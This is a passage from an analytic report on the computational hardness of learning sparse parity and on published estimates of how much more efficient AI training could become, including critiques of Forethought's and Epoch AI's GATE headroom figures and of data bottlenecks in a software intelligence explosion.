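If the labels contain no errors, a learner can find the ten switches with hardly any search. Suppose the lamp is on when only switches 1 and 3 are up, and off when only switches 1, 3 and 5 are up. The two examples differ only in switch 5, so it must be one of the ten.

Two random examples rarely differ in just one switch, but combining several examples can isolate a single switch. Each example is a linear equation in 100 unknowns, one for each switch, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination, the usual school method for solving simultaneous equations, adds equations together until each contains only one unknown. It needs slightly more than 100 examples and about 100^3 = 10^6 steps, which is twice as many examples as the search but 10 million times less computation. The query bound doesn't apply because the method works with individual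 examples.

Wrong labels ruin this method because each addition combines the errors. If 10 percent of labels are wrong, the sum of two has an 82 percent chance of being right, the sum of ten has a 55 percent chance, and the sum of 50 has almost exactly a 50 percent chance. Elimination on 100 equations typically adds about 50 of them together to solve for each unknown. Averaging tolerates wrong labels much better. The same errors shrink every correlation by a fifth, which a learner can offset with about 1.6 times as many examples. Barak and colleagues found that their networks still learned from noisy labels.

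With only 100 switches, a learner could keep drawing sets of 100 examples until it found one with no wrong labels. This would take about 38,000 attempts on average and roughly 10^11 steps, 100 times fewer than the search. With 1,000 switches, this method is impractical because the chance that a set of 1,000 examples has no wrong labels is about 10^-46.

No known method avoids the search altogether when the labels are noisy. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that the best known method, by Valiant, takes n^(ck) steps for some c below 1. A smaller c can greatly reduce the computation, but the exponent still grows in proportion to k.

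### Better examples and intermediate steps

A learner that can set the switches itself doesn't need to search. It can record the lamp's state with all the switches down, then raise each one in turn and see whether the lamp changes, which takes 101 tests. If each result has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, repeating every test 15 times and taking the majority result leaves less than a 1 percent chance of any mistake.

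Choosing examples can also help with less artificial problems. One is to find nearly the best rule that gives each input variable a weight and compares the weighted sum with a threshold, when no such rule fits the labels perfectly. Barak and colleagues list this among the problems that theorists have shown to be hard if parity is hard. For inputs of n random bits, the best earlier method took n^poly(1/ε) steps to get within ε of the lowest possible error, where poly stands for some fixed polynomial. *Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) gives a method that chooses its own inputs and takes poly(n) + 2^poly(1/ε) steps. Higher accuracy still takes many more steps, but the number added no longer depends on n.

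Passive learners benefit from easier examples too. Suppose each switch is down 90 percent of the time. Most of the ten hidden switches are usually down, so raising one of them often changes the lamp in a predictable direction. Each hidden switch has a covariance of about 0.05 with the lamp (counting states as +1 and −1), while the others have none, and about 4,000 examples are enough to tell the hidden switches from the rest. A teacher could start with such examples and move on to random ones once the learner had found the switches. But the bias has to be strong. If each switch is down 60 percent of the time, the same method needs about 10^14 examples, which is worse than searching.

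Written intermediate steps make the problem even easier. Suppose each example comes with notes giving the state of the first hidden switch, then the parity of the first two, then the first three, and so on. Comparing each note with the previous one isolates a single switch. The learner has to consider 100 candidates for the first switch, 99 for the second and so on, or 955 in total instead of 1.7 × 10^13. About 17 examples are almost certainly enough to identify all ten. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) makes the same point about neural networks. Revealing one bit of a three-bit parity turns it into a two-bit parity, which a network can learn from a number of examples roughly proportional to the input's length. The paper reports that theorists conjecture that, without such help, ordinary networks of limited width and depth need at least on the order of n^(k−1)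 steps, but have proved this only in special cases.

Only someone who already knows which switches matter can write the notes, so somebody has to do the search first, as in the earlier boundary problem.

### What the lower bounds assume

The proof of the query bound doesn't assume that any particular problem is hard, but the bound covers only learners that receive rough averages. Barak and colleagues cite a theorem by Kol and others that no method with too little memory can learn sparse parity efficiently, even from perfect labels, when k grows with n. Elimination avoids this limit by storing its equations, which takes about 10,000 bits for the panel of 100 switches. Even a small neural network has more memory than that.

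Bounds that cover all practical learners rest on conjectures. The most relevant one is that learning noisy sparse parity takes at least about n^(ck) steps, for some constant c above zero. Alekhnovich first stated a conjecture of this kind in 2003, and several encryption schemes depend on it. Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe the conjecture holds even when the share of wrong labels shrinks towards zero as n grows.

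If the conjecture is true, many other learning problems are also hard. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) considers random strings whose probabilities depend on only k of their n bits. It shows how to turn any program that learns these probabilities into one that learns noisy parity, with a slowdown that depends on k and the noise but not on n. So a fast program for learning the probabilities would refute the conjecture.

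Other bounds assume that 3-SAT is hard. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether a list of conditions can all be met at once, where each condition specifies true or false for each of three statements and is met if at least one of them matches. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for n statements and some constant c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with a second refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

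This means ETH no longer supports any of the bounds derived from it. One of these bounds, which may still be true, is that no method for finding k people who all know each other in a network of n can do much better than checking every group of k. The number of steps would then grow roughly as n^k, much as it does for parity.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recovers many such bounds in a slightly weaker form by deriving them from the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict. ETH ruled out any running time of 2^o(n), while the older hypothesis rules out 2^(n^c) for any c below 1, such as 0.99. When n is one million, n^0.99 is still about 870,000. The refutation also changes nothing in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on any input with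 fewer than 2^131071 statements and conditions.

The parity bounds don't depend on ETH. The query bound needs no such assumption, and the conjecture about noisy parity is a separate one about random examples. The new algorithm doesn't seem to undermine that conjecture. A list of the ten hidden switches takes only 44 bits, but expressing the noisy problem as 3-SAT would take thousands of statements, so even a much faster 3-SAT algorithm could be slower than searching the candidates directly. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list from early October, includes 40 groups of computer-science results, none of which concerns noisy parity. That is only weak evidence that the problem is hard, since nobody has said how much effort OpenAI's model spent on it.

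Other bounds assume that the learning with errors problem is hard. This problem resembles noisy parity, but it uses remainders after division by a larger number instead of odd and even, and each answer is off by a small amount. It is closely related to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), its running time grows as n^O(log n) for a fixed number of structured components of size n, which is far slower than exponential growth.

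The algorithm doesn't affect bounds that assume ordinary learning with errors, which has no such structure. CIRG, a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems and no better classical attack on any mainstream system, structured or unstructured. Other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Ryan (2026) adds in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack beats older ones only for structures far larger than the sizes of 256 to 1,024 used in current standards. CIRG also mentions separate attacks that use the refutation of ETH to solve structured lattice problems slightly faster on ordinary computers, so bounds based on structured lattices have lost some support from both quantum and classical attacks.

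| Lower bound | Learners it covers | What it rests on | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity takes about n^k queries | those that see only rough averages | proof | unchanged |
| Sparse parity is hard with little memory | those with too little memory | proof | unchanged |
| Noisy sparse parity takes about n^(ck) steps | all practical learners | conjecture | no known refutation |
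| Bounds from ordinary learning with errors | all practical learners | conjecture about unstructured lattices | somewhat better supported |
| Bounds from ETH | all practical learners | a false hypothesis | unsupported, but many return in a weaker form |

### How much of ordinary learning is like parity

Most natural tasks seem much easier than parity because a partly correct rule helps. For example, knowing only that adjectives usually precede nouns in English helps someone predict text. Natural data is also far from uniformly random, and much text includes intermediate steps, such as worked solutions in mathematics. Each of these features can make the search much smaller.

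Language models' loss falls smoothly, which is some evidence for this view, since a model facing one huge parity would make no visible progress for most of its training. But many separate searches of different sizes, each ending in a sudden drop, can also produce a smooth average. Barak and colleagues leave open how far tasks such as writing programs contain searches like parity. Edelman and colleagues report that sparse parity can be a useful stand-in for real problems in which a few individual inputs matter. That is evidence of some resemblance, but it doesn't show that these problems have many hidden inputs that are useless until the learner has all of them.

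Some tasks closely resemble parity. Codebreaking does by design, because a nearly correct key to a good cipher works no better than a random one. Training a model on hard problems can also be similar to parity if the model is rewarded only for a correct final answer and almost never reaches one. Partial solutions or easier problems then help for the same reason that notes help with the switches.

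Algorithms that don't rely on gradients can learn noise-free parity with far less computation. Elimination finds 20 hidden switches out of 1,000 in about 10^9 steps, while a learner restricted to rough averages is limited by the 3.4 × 10^41 possible candidates. The second number is more than 10^32 times the first, and the ratio grows without limit as n and k increase. The query bound is proved, but it doesn't limit better algorithms in general. However, elimination works only because parity without errors is a system of linear equations, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for learning language.

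If the conjecture about noisy parity is true, some tasks leave no such room, because every practical method needs a huge search to learn them from random examples. But the same limit would apply to brains. Whatever a person learns takes no more computation than one brain performs in a lifetime, plus what evolution and other people supplied. Tasks that need a longer search therefore can't explain why people learn from less data than models do. They could limit how quickly any learner discovers things that nobody yet knows how to teach.

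## Published estimates of the gains still to come

No theorem or measurement shows how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) more efficient AI training could still become. Forecasters estimate this anyway, because it determines how far AI could improve on a fixed supply of chips. Their published estimates range from 1 to 16 OOMs. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because the forecasters start from different points and measure different things.

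### Five estimates from 2025

Forethought's March 2025 note starts from GPT-6, then a future model. It assumes the jump in training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-6 will match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so GPT-6 will take 10^29 FLOP to train. That is 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more than the 10^24 FLOP usually estimated for a human lifetime. The note adds 4 to 10 OOMs for improvements on human learning, for a total of 9 to 15 OOMs, with a midpoint of about 12.

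Forethought's longer paper of August 2025 starts instead from the level of ability at which an AI company could replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster. The paper assumes that training such a system takes 10^28 FLOP, which is 4 OOMs above the brain, and widens that gap to a range of 2 to 6 OOMs. Adding the same 4 to 10 OOMs gives a total of 6 to 16.

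*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the gap between AI training and human learning at a factor of 100,000, the same as the first part of the March estimate.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI might automate the economy, caps software efficiency at a multiple of its level at the start of 2025. Its table of inputs gives a default cap of 10^4 and a range of 50 to 10^8, but the accompanying text puts the cap at 10^5. These figures cover only the current deep learning paradigm, so a completely different kind of learner could exceed them.

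The lowest estimate is from Erdil and Barnett (2025). According to Forethought, they doubt that a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, would last for more than one order of magnitude of progress.

| Estimate | Starting point | Method | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | a future model trained with 10^29 FLOP | gap to the brain, plus improvements on the brain | about 12 |
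| Forethought, August 2025 | AI that fully automates AI research | the same, with 10^28 FLOP | 6 to 16 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI training compared with human learning | gap to the brain only | 5 |
| *GATE* | software at the start of 2025 | three rough arguments | 1.7 to 8, default 4 or 5 |
| Erdil and Barnett | start of a software intelligence explosion | scepticism about how long it lasts | at most 1 |

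These five estimates are not independent evidence. Researchers at Forethought produced three of them, and those three, along with part of GATE's reasoning, rely on the same estimate for the brain.

Erdil and Barnett's figure also measures something different from the rest. AI research could stop speeding itself up long before software reaches any limit. In Forethought's model, this depends on r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress speeds up while r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Forethought's median for r is 1.2 at the start, and the model lowers it in equal steps to zero at the limit, so r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. If the limit is 11 OOMs away, the middle of Forethought's range, progress stops accelerating after about 1.8 OOMs.

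Progress would still be fast for some time after that, and Forethought expects the explosion to last for at least several OOMs. But the two sides disagree much less about how long progress would accelerate than the figures "at most 1" and "6 to 16" suggest.

The guess about headroom also affected Forethought's value for r. Forethought started from data on image recognition and made several adjustments to reach 1.7. It then subtracted 0.5 because it assumed r would decline by 2030 as software approached a limit about 10 OOMs away. A closer limit would have made r lower from the start.

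### Seven factors beyond the brain

Forethought estimates how far learning efficiency could rise above the human level by multiplying seven factors. The first three concern the data a person learns from, and the other four concern the brain and how people work together.

| Improvement | Reason | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data per synapse | people don't live long enough to train a brain fully | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
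| More relevant data | an expert spends at most 8 hours a day on relevant learning | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | carefully prepared material teaches faster | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| No biological constraints | signals are slow, and synapses learn only from nearby activity | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Best human traits combined | people differ greatly in ability | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better learning algorithm | evolution searched blindly and had a small genome to work with | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
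| Better coordination | AI copies could share their internal states instead of talking | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |

Multiplying the low ends gives about 7,300, or 3.9 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and multiplying the high ends gives 9 × 10^13, or 14 OOMs. Forethought considered 14 OOMs extremely high and suspected that it had counted some gains twice, so it lowered the top of the range to 10 OOMs.

To reach either end of the full range, all seven guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose instead that the factors are independent and that each range is equally likely to contain the true value. Some errors then cancel out, and the half-widths of the ranges combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

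√(2² + 0.26² + 1² + 0.76² + 0.26² + 0.5² + 0.26²) = 2.46.

The centre is 8.9 orders of magnitude, so the combined range is about 6.5 to 11.4. This range is narrower than 4 to 14, and its low end is well above Forethought's.

The errors probably aren't independent, though. The same researchers chose all seven ranges, with little data for most of them, and all seven rest on the view that human learning is far from the best possible. If that view underrates people, most of the factors are too high at once. A wide range therefore reflects the uncertainty better than the narrow one, but it should extend further down as well as up. Every factor's range starts at 3 or more, although the method doesn't rule out a true value of 1 for some of them.

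The extra data per synapse contributes 3 of the 8.9 OOMs in the central estimate and about two-thirds of the uncertainty in the independent calculation. This factor comes from applying the Chinchilla scaling law to the brain, which also implies that an adult learns no better than a language model of about 250 million parameters. Without this factor, the central estimate falls to 5.9 OOMs and the independent calculation's range to 4.5–7.3.

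Some of the other factors overlap. The paper gives gradient descent, which can adjust every part of a network at once, as an example of freedom from biological constraints, but it is also a better learning algorithm. The differences between people probably partly reflect differences in their learning algorithms too. Better coordination is harder to justify as learning efficiency, because it would make a large team more capable without reducing the computation each member needs to learn something.

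A less obvious problem is that Forethought adds this total to the gap between AI and the brain, even though current AI systems already have several of the advantages in the table. They learn by gradient descent, share weights between different parts of a network, and train on far more data per parameter than a brain gets per synapse. Yet Forethought assumes they are still 4 OOMs less efficient than people. To gain the full 11 OOMs, developers would need to find whatever makes the brain efficient and combine it with AI's current advantages.

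That might be possible, but some of these advantages could conflict. A brain may learn from little data partly because it has so many synapses for each thing it experiences. A smaller model trained on more data would use less computation but give up that advantage. Forethought acknowledges that the first human-level AI will run on hardware with its own constraints, such as slow access to memory, and that evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together.

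The sum also mixes upward headroom (more ability from the same compute) with downward headroom (the same ability from less compute). Forethought treats its 4 to 10 OOMs as upward headroom, but it derived the largest factor by calculating how much less compute could match the brain's performance, which is downward headroom. The gap of 4 OOMs between AI and the brain is also downward, since it compares the compute two learners need for the same ability.

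The largest factor depends heavily on the direction. If a model with better proportions used as much compute as the brain, a brain with the same 30 years of experience could never match it, however many synapses it had, because its loss would still include the full penalty for limited data. The upward figure is therefore infinite, so the factor of 10 to 100,000 can't represent both directions, and a sum of such factors doesn't clearly measure the distance to a limit.

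Forethought reports that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 improved by 2 OOMs in three years, and that Epoch AI found no examples of much bigger gains over any period. An estimate of 6 to 16 OOMs goes far beyond any recorded gain, so the record doesn't directly support most of the range. The estimate could still be right, since the field is young.

### A minimum worked out from ImageNet

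GATE is the only one of the five that tries to calculate a minimum amount of training compute from a theorem. It uses image classification, the task of identifying which of 1,000 kinds of object appears in a picture. The pictures come from ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million labelled training images.

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem concerns networks that fit their training examples closely and respond smoothly, so that a small change in a picture changes the output only slightly. Such a network needs at least about n × d parameters to fit n examples in d dimensions. A picture contains hundreds of thousands of pixels, but realistic pictures vary in far fewer ways, and *GATE* takes d to be about 40.

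For n it uses 1,000, the number of classes, which gives 40,000 parameters. It also has to estimate the amount of data. Cutting a picture of 500 × 500 pixels into patches of 8 × 8 gives about 4,000 patches, each of which plays the part of a token. GATE assumes that better algorithms could reduce this to 400. With 1,000 pictures, the total is 400,000 tokens, and the usual rule for training compute gives

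6 × 40,000 × 400,000 ≈ 10^11 FLOP.

ViT-Huge/14, the network that GATE uses for comparison, took 4 × 10^21 FLOP to train and classifies 89 percent of the test pictures correctly. The calculation therefore suggests room for more than 10 orders of magnitude of improvement.

In the theorem, n is the number of training examples, but the calculation sets it to 1,000, the number of classes. The calculation therefore describes a network that learns from one picture of each class. No theorem implies that such a network could classify 89 percent of new pictures correctly, which would require it to recognise every breed of dog after seeing a single photograph. Because both the number of parameters and the amount of data depend on n, the mistake affects the result twice.

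| Value used for n | Parameters | Training compute | Room below ViT-Huge/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 40,000 | 10^11 FLOP | 10.6 OOMs |
| 1.28 million ImageNet pictures | 51 million | 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP | 4.4 OOMs |
| 300 million pictures | 12 billion | 9 × 10^21 FLOP | none |

The correction reduces the gap from 10.6 OOMs to 4.4. Without the assumed tenfold reduction in patches, it would be 3.4.

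The last row of the table shows that even the corrected figure isn't a true minimum. Before it learned to classify ImageNet pictures, ViT-Huge/14 had trained on about 300 million others. If n includes these, the formula's minimum is about twice the compute the network used. This is possible because the theorem applies only to networks that fit their training labels very closely, including any errors in them, and a good classifier doesn't have to. A better method might also need fewer examples, and the theorem doesn't limit how few. So the calculation gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the compute needed for image recognition, and it is even less informative about language.

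*GATE* calls its estimate highly speculative and offers two more arguments. The first compares the brain's 10^24 FLOP with Tom Davidson's 2023 estimate that training human-level AI would take 10^36 FLOP, a gap of 12 OOMs. The second extends the historical trend, in which efficiency had improved by about 0.4 OOMs a year, or 4 OOMs since 2014. *GATE* puts the chance of another 4 OOMs at better than even.

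GATE's three arguments therefore give about 10, 12 and 4 OOMs. The range it adopts stops at 8, below two of these results, and its default of 4 or 5 is close to the third. In practice, the default rests mainly on the idea that a trend that has lasted for 4 OOMs will probably last for about 4 more. This is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known, but it provides no information about where the limit is.

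### Training runs below 10^26 FLOP

Each comparison with the brain divides the compute of an assumed training run by 10^24 FLOP, so the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption. Davidson's 10^36 FLOP gives a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, while Forethought's 10^29 and 10^28 give gaps of 5 and 4. At the time, no developer had trained a model with close to this much compute.

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that some of these models set new records on tests of ability, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes a further remark that many used considerably less, and reports a clarification that the figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement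 learning.

A model trained with 10^26 FLOP used 2 OOMs more compute than a brain uses in a lifetime, and for most of these models the gap is smaller. But Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public information, points out in a reply to backslashN that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If Fable used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as he supposes, its gap is about 2.5 OOMs.

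The comparison also assumes that the models and people have similar abilities. The models know far more than any one person but need many more examples to learn a new skill. Forethought's figure of 10^28 FLOP was for a system that could replace every researcher at an AI company, which is more than most of these models were built to do. If such a system takes ten times as much compute as Kaplan's threshold, the gap is 3 OOMs.

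Estimates for the brain are at least as uncertain. They range from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP for a human lifetime, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could be as efficient as a person or four orders of magnitude less efficient. The brain's existence therefore no longer proves that AI could use much less compute, as it seemed to when the comparison was with models trained with 10^28 or 10^29 FLOP.

The gap in data hasn't closed in the same way. Patel estimates that a person gets 200 million tokens of language. A model that trains on 50 trillion tokens gets 250,000 times as much, a difference of 5.4 OOMs. If the training run takes 10^26 FLOP, the model performs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. Dividing a brain's 10^24 FLOP by 200 million tokens gives 5 × 10^15 operations per token. People therefore use about 2,500 times as much computation per token, although the brain uses most of it for other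 things, such as vision and movement.

The brain shows that a learner can manage with far fewer words than language models use, but perhaps only by doing much more computation on each word or by learning from its senses. A developer who copied how the brain learns might need far less data but only slightly less compute.

If AI that automates AI research turns out to need only 10^26 FLOP, the first part of Forethought's estimate falls from about 4 orders of magnitude to 2, and the centre of the total range falls from 11 to 9. The rest of the estimate, for improvements on the brain, doesn't change.

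Progress since Forethought's March note explains only part of the difference between 10^29 and 10^26. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it fell by a factor of about 22 between March 2025 and December 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would then match one of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP using March 2025 methods. That is still 1.7 OOMs below 10^29, because Forethought was picturing a larger system than the ones Kaplan described.

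### How fast software improves

The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Older measurements followed one test at a time, but models soon reach the top score on most tests, which hides any further progress. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one ability scale. They assumed that a model's score depends only on the difference between its ability and the test's difficulty, and estimated abilities and difficulties from the data. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent.

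They then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better software with the formula

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b measures the quality of the software. Comparing models of different sizes from the same family, which share training methods and data, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, would increase ability by the same amount, so the compute needed for a fixed ability falls to about a sixth of its previous level each year.

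The main weakness is the estimate of k, which comes from only three families of Llama models with four models each. The first two families imply that the compute needed falls 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why its rate is so different. They give a full range of 1 to 50. When they tracked the models with the most efficient software at each date, instead of the most capable models, they found a central rate of about 9-fold.

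An online analysis, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests an even higher figure. It estimates how much less compute later models need to match an ability that an earlier model reached. A commenter objects that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A later model can easily look 60 times more efficient than one of these. The figure is useful for estimating how quickly a latecomer can copy an existing ability, but it exaggerates how quickly the best methods improve.

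All these rates depend on the assumption that k stays the same as software improves. Under that assumption, the curves of ability against compute for old and new methods are parallel, so upward and downward gains are equal. If newer methods help more at large scale, as transformers did compared with LSTMs, progress is faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, and a single rate can't describe both. Ho and colleagues say they don't have enough data to test this.

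If software improved sixfold a year, it gained about 1.5 OOMs between the start of 2025 and December 2026. The table compares each estimate with the gain since the start of 2025 for GATE and since March 2025 for the others.

| Estimate | Headroom in OOMs | Used by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE*, low end | 1.7 | 88% |
| *GATE*, default in the table | 4 | 38% |
| *GATE*, default in the text | 5 | 30% |
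| *GATE*, high end | 8 | 19% |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 5 | 27% |
| Forethought, March 2025 | 12 | 11% |

Forethought's August estimate isn't in the table because it covers only gains made after AI fully automates AI research. Progress before then still matters because, according to the paper, earlier AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements, which would leave software closer to its limits.

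The low end of GATE's range, a 50-fold gain in software efficiency from the start of 2025, will soon be testable. At the current pace, software will reach that level by about March 2027, and if it keeps improving at the same rate, the estimate was too low. GATE also assumed that software would initially improve by 70 percent a year, which would have produced only about half an order of magnitude of improvement so far, a third of the measured amount.

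Uncertainty in the measured rate could change most of these conclusions. If efficiency has not improved, the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, none of the headroom has been used. If it has improved 50-fold a year, software has gained 3.3 OOMs in less than two years, more than 80 percent of GATE's default headroom. The data also end in 2025. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026, but Radar Digital reports that measured ability did not show a matching speedup.

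Software probably accounts for at least half of recent progress. With compute held fixed, ability would have risen by about 0.3 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 0.55 for the most capable models. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of perhaps 60 or 80 percent for the share of progress that comes from better algorithms. Forethought's August paper assumes half. It also converts 6 to 16 OOMs into 6 to 16 years of progress, because hardware and software together have increased effective compute about tenfold a year. If software alone continued to provide a sixfold gain each year, covering 11 OOMs would take 14 years.

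### When human data runs out

In these measurements, better software includes better data. The models within each Llama family shared both data and algorithms, so b rises when either improves. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls it quite plausible that better data produced a large part of the measured efficiency gains.

Nobody has measured how much of the improvement in efficiency came from data rather than algorithms. If the two contributed equally to a sixfold yearly improvement, each improved efficiency by √6, or about 2.4-fold a year. If data accounted for three-quarters of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms improved efficiency by only 1.6-fold a year. In that case, the learning algorithm has advanced much more slowly than the sixfold rate, and more of the gap to the brain's algorithm may remain. But gains from data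 could also become harder to get sooner.

Forethought describes a human-quality ceiling, the best data developers can get from human experts or from things people have built. So far, developers have improved their data by moving closer to this ceiling. They filter out poor text, rewrite good text in new forms and pay skilled people for demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Companies also turn human-written software into exercises in which an AI has to reproduce the program.

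An AI above the ceiling has nobody left to copy, so it has to produce better work than any it has seen, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual, and then train on the result. This is possible because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. AlphaZero surpassed human play this way, learning from its own games. But a game of Go has a clear winner, while an AI that tries to write a better research plan may have no quick way to tell whether it has succeeded.

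Making such data also takes computation, which estimates of training efficiency can omit. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to each problem and a program keeps only the best one. By the usual rule, writing a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so each token kept for training takes 200 operations per parameter to produce and 6 to learn from. If the better data shortens training 300-fold, the top of Forethought's range for that factor, total computation falls only about ninefold. Developers can reduce the computation per model by using the same data to train many models, but they need new data whenever the models outgrow it.

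Forethought expects a one-time slowdown at the ceiling. It argues that creating data from scratch makes every later step harder by about the same amount. For example, suppose three successive improvements in AI would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months with human data available. If each takes 50 percent longer without that data, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so each step is still shorter than the one before.

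This works only if the handicap stays constant. Suppose AI's work gets harder to check as AI moves further above human level, so the handicap grows from 1.5 at the first step to 2.25 at the second and 3.4 at the third. Each step then takes 18 months, and progress no longer accelerates. Forethought's best evidence that the effect is small is that data in many areas has already been approaching the ceiling. If software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which Forethought thinks plausible, the ceiling may not matter much. But evidence from just below the ceiling doesn't show how quickly the difficulty grows above it.

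A second slowdown could come from AI's own discoveries. Current models are good at working with the transformer because millions of articles, tutorials and programs explain or use it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. A human researcher could learn the new method from one good paper, but a model that needs thousands of examples would be worse at working with its invention than with the method it replaced. It could write the tutorials itself, though today's models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text. Forethought calls this slowdown a paradigm tax, and expects it to disappear once AI learns from about as little data as people do.

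Forethought's answer to the shortage of data therefore depends on closing the gap in sample efficiency, which remains even though most of the gap in compute has closed. It expects AI researchers running in a data centre to discover a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Such an algorithm could learn thousands of jobs from a few months of recordings. Forethought points out that learning algorithms transfer to new tasks much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both games. This is a good reason to think the new algorithm would be widely useful, but it is not a good reason to think AI would find it soon.

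A shortage of compute could do more to prevent acceleration than a shortage of data. Researchers can reuse the same data in any number of experiments, but the benefits of some new methods appear only in larger training runs. Forethought says that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve its estimate of r. Halving the August median of 1.2 gives 0.6, although that median already includes some allowance for fixed hardware. With r at 0.6, each doubling of software would take longer than the last from the start, even if the limit were still 16 OOMs away.
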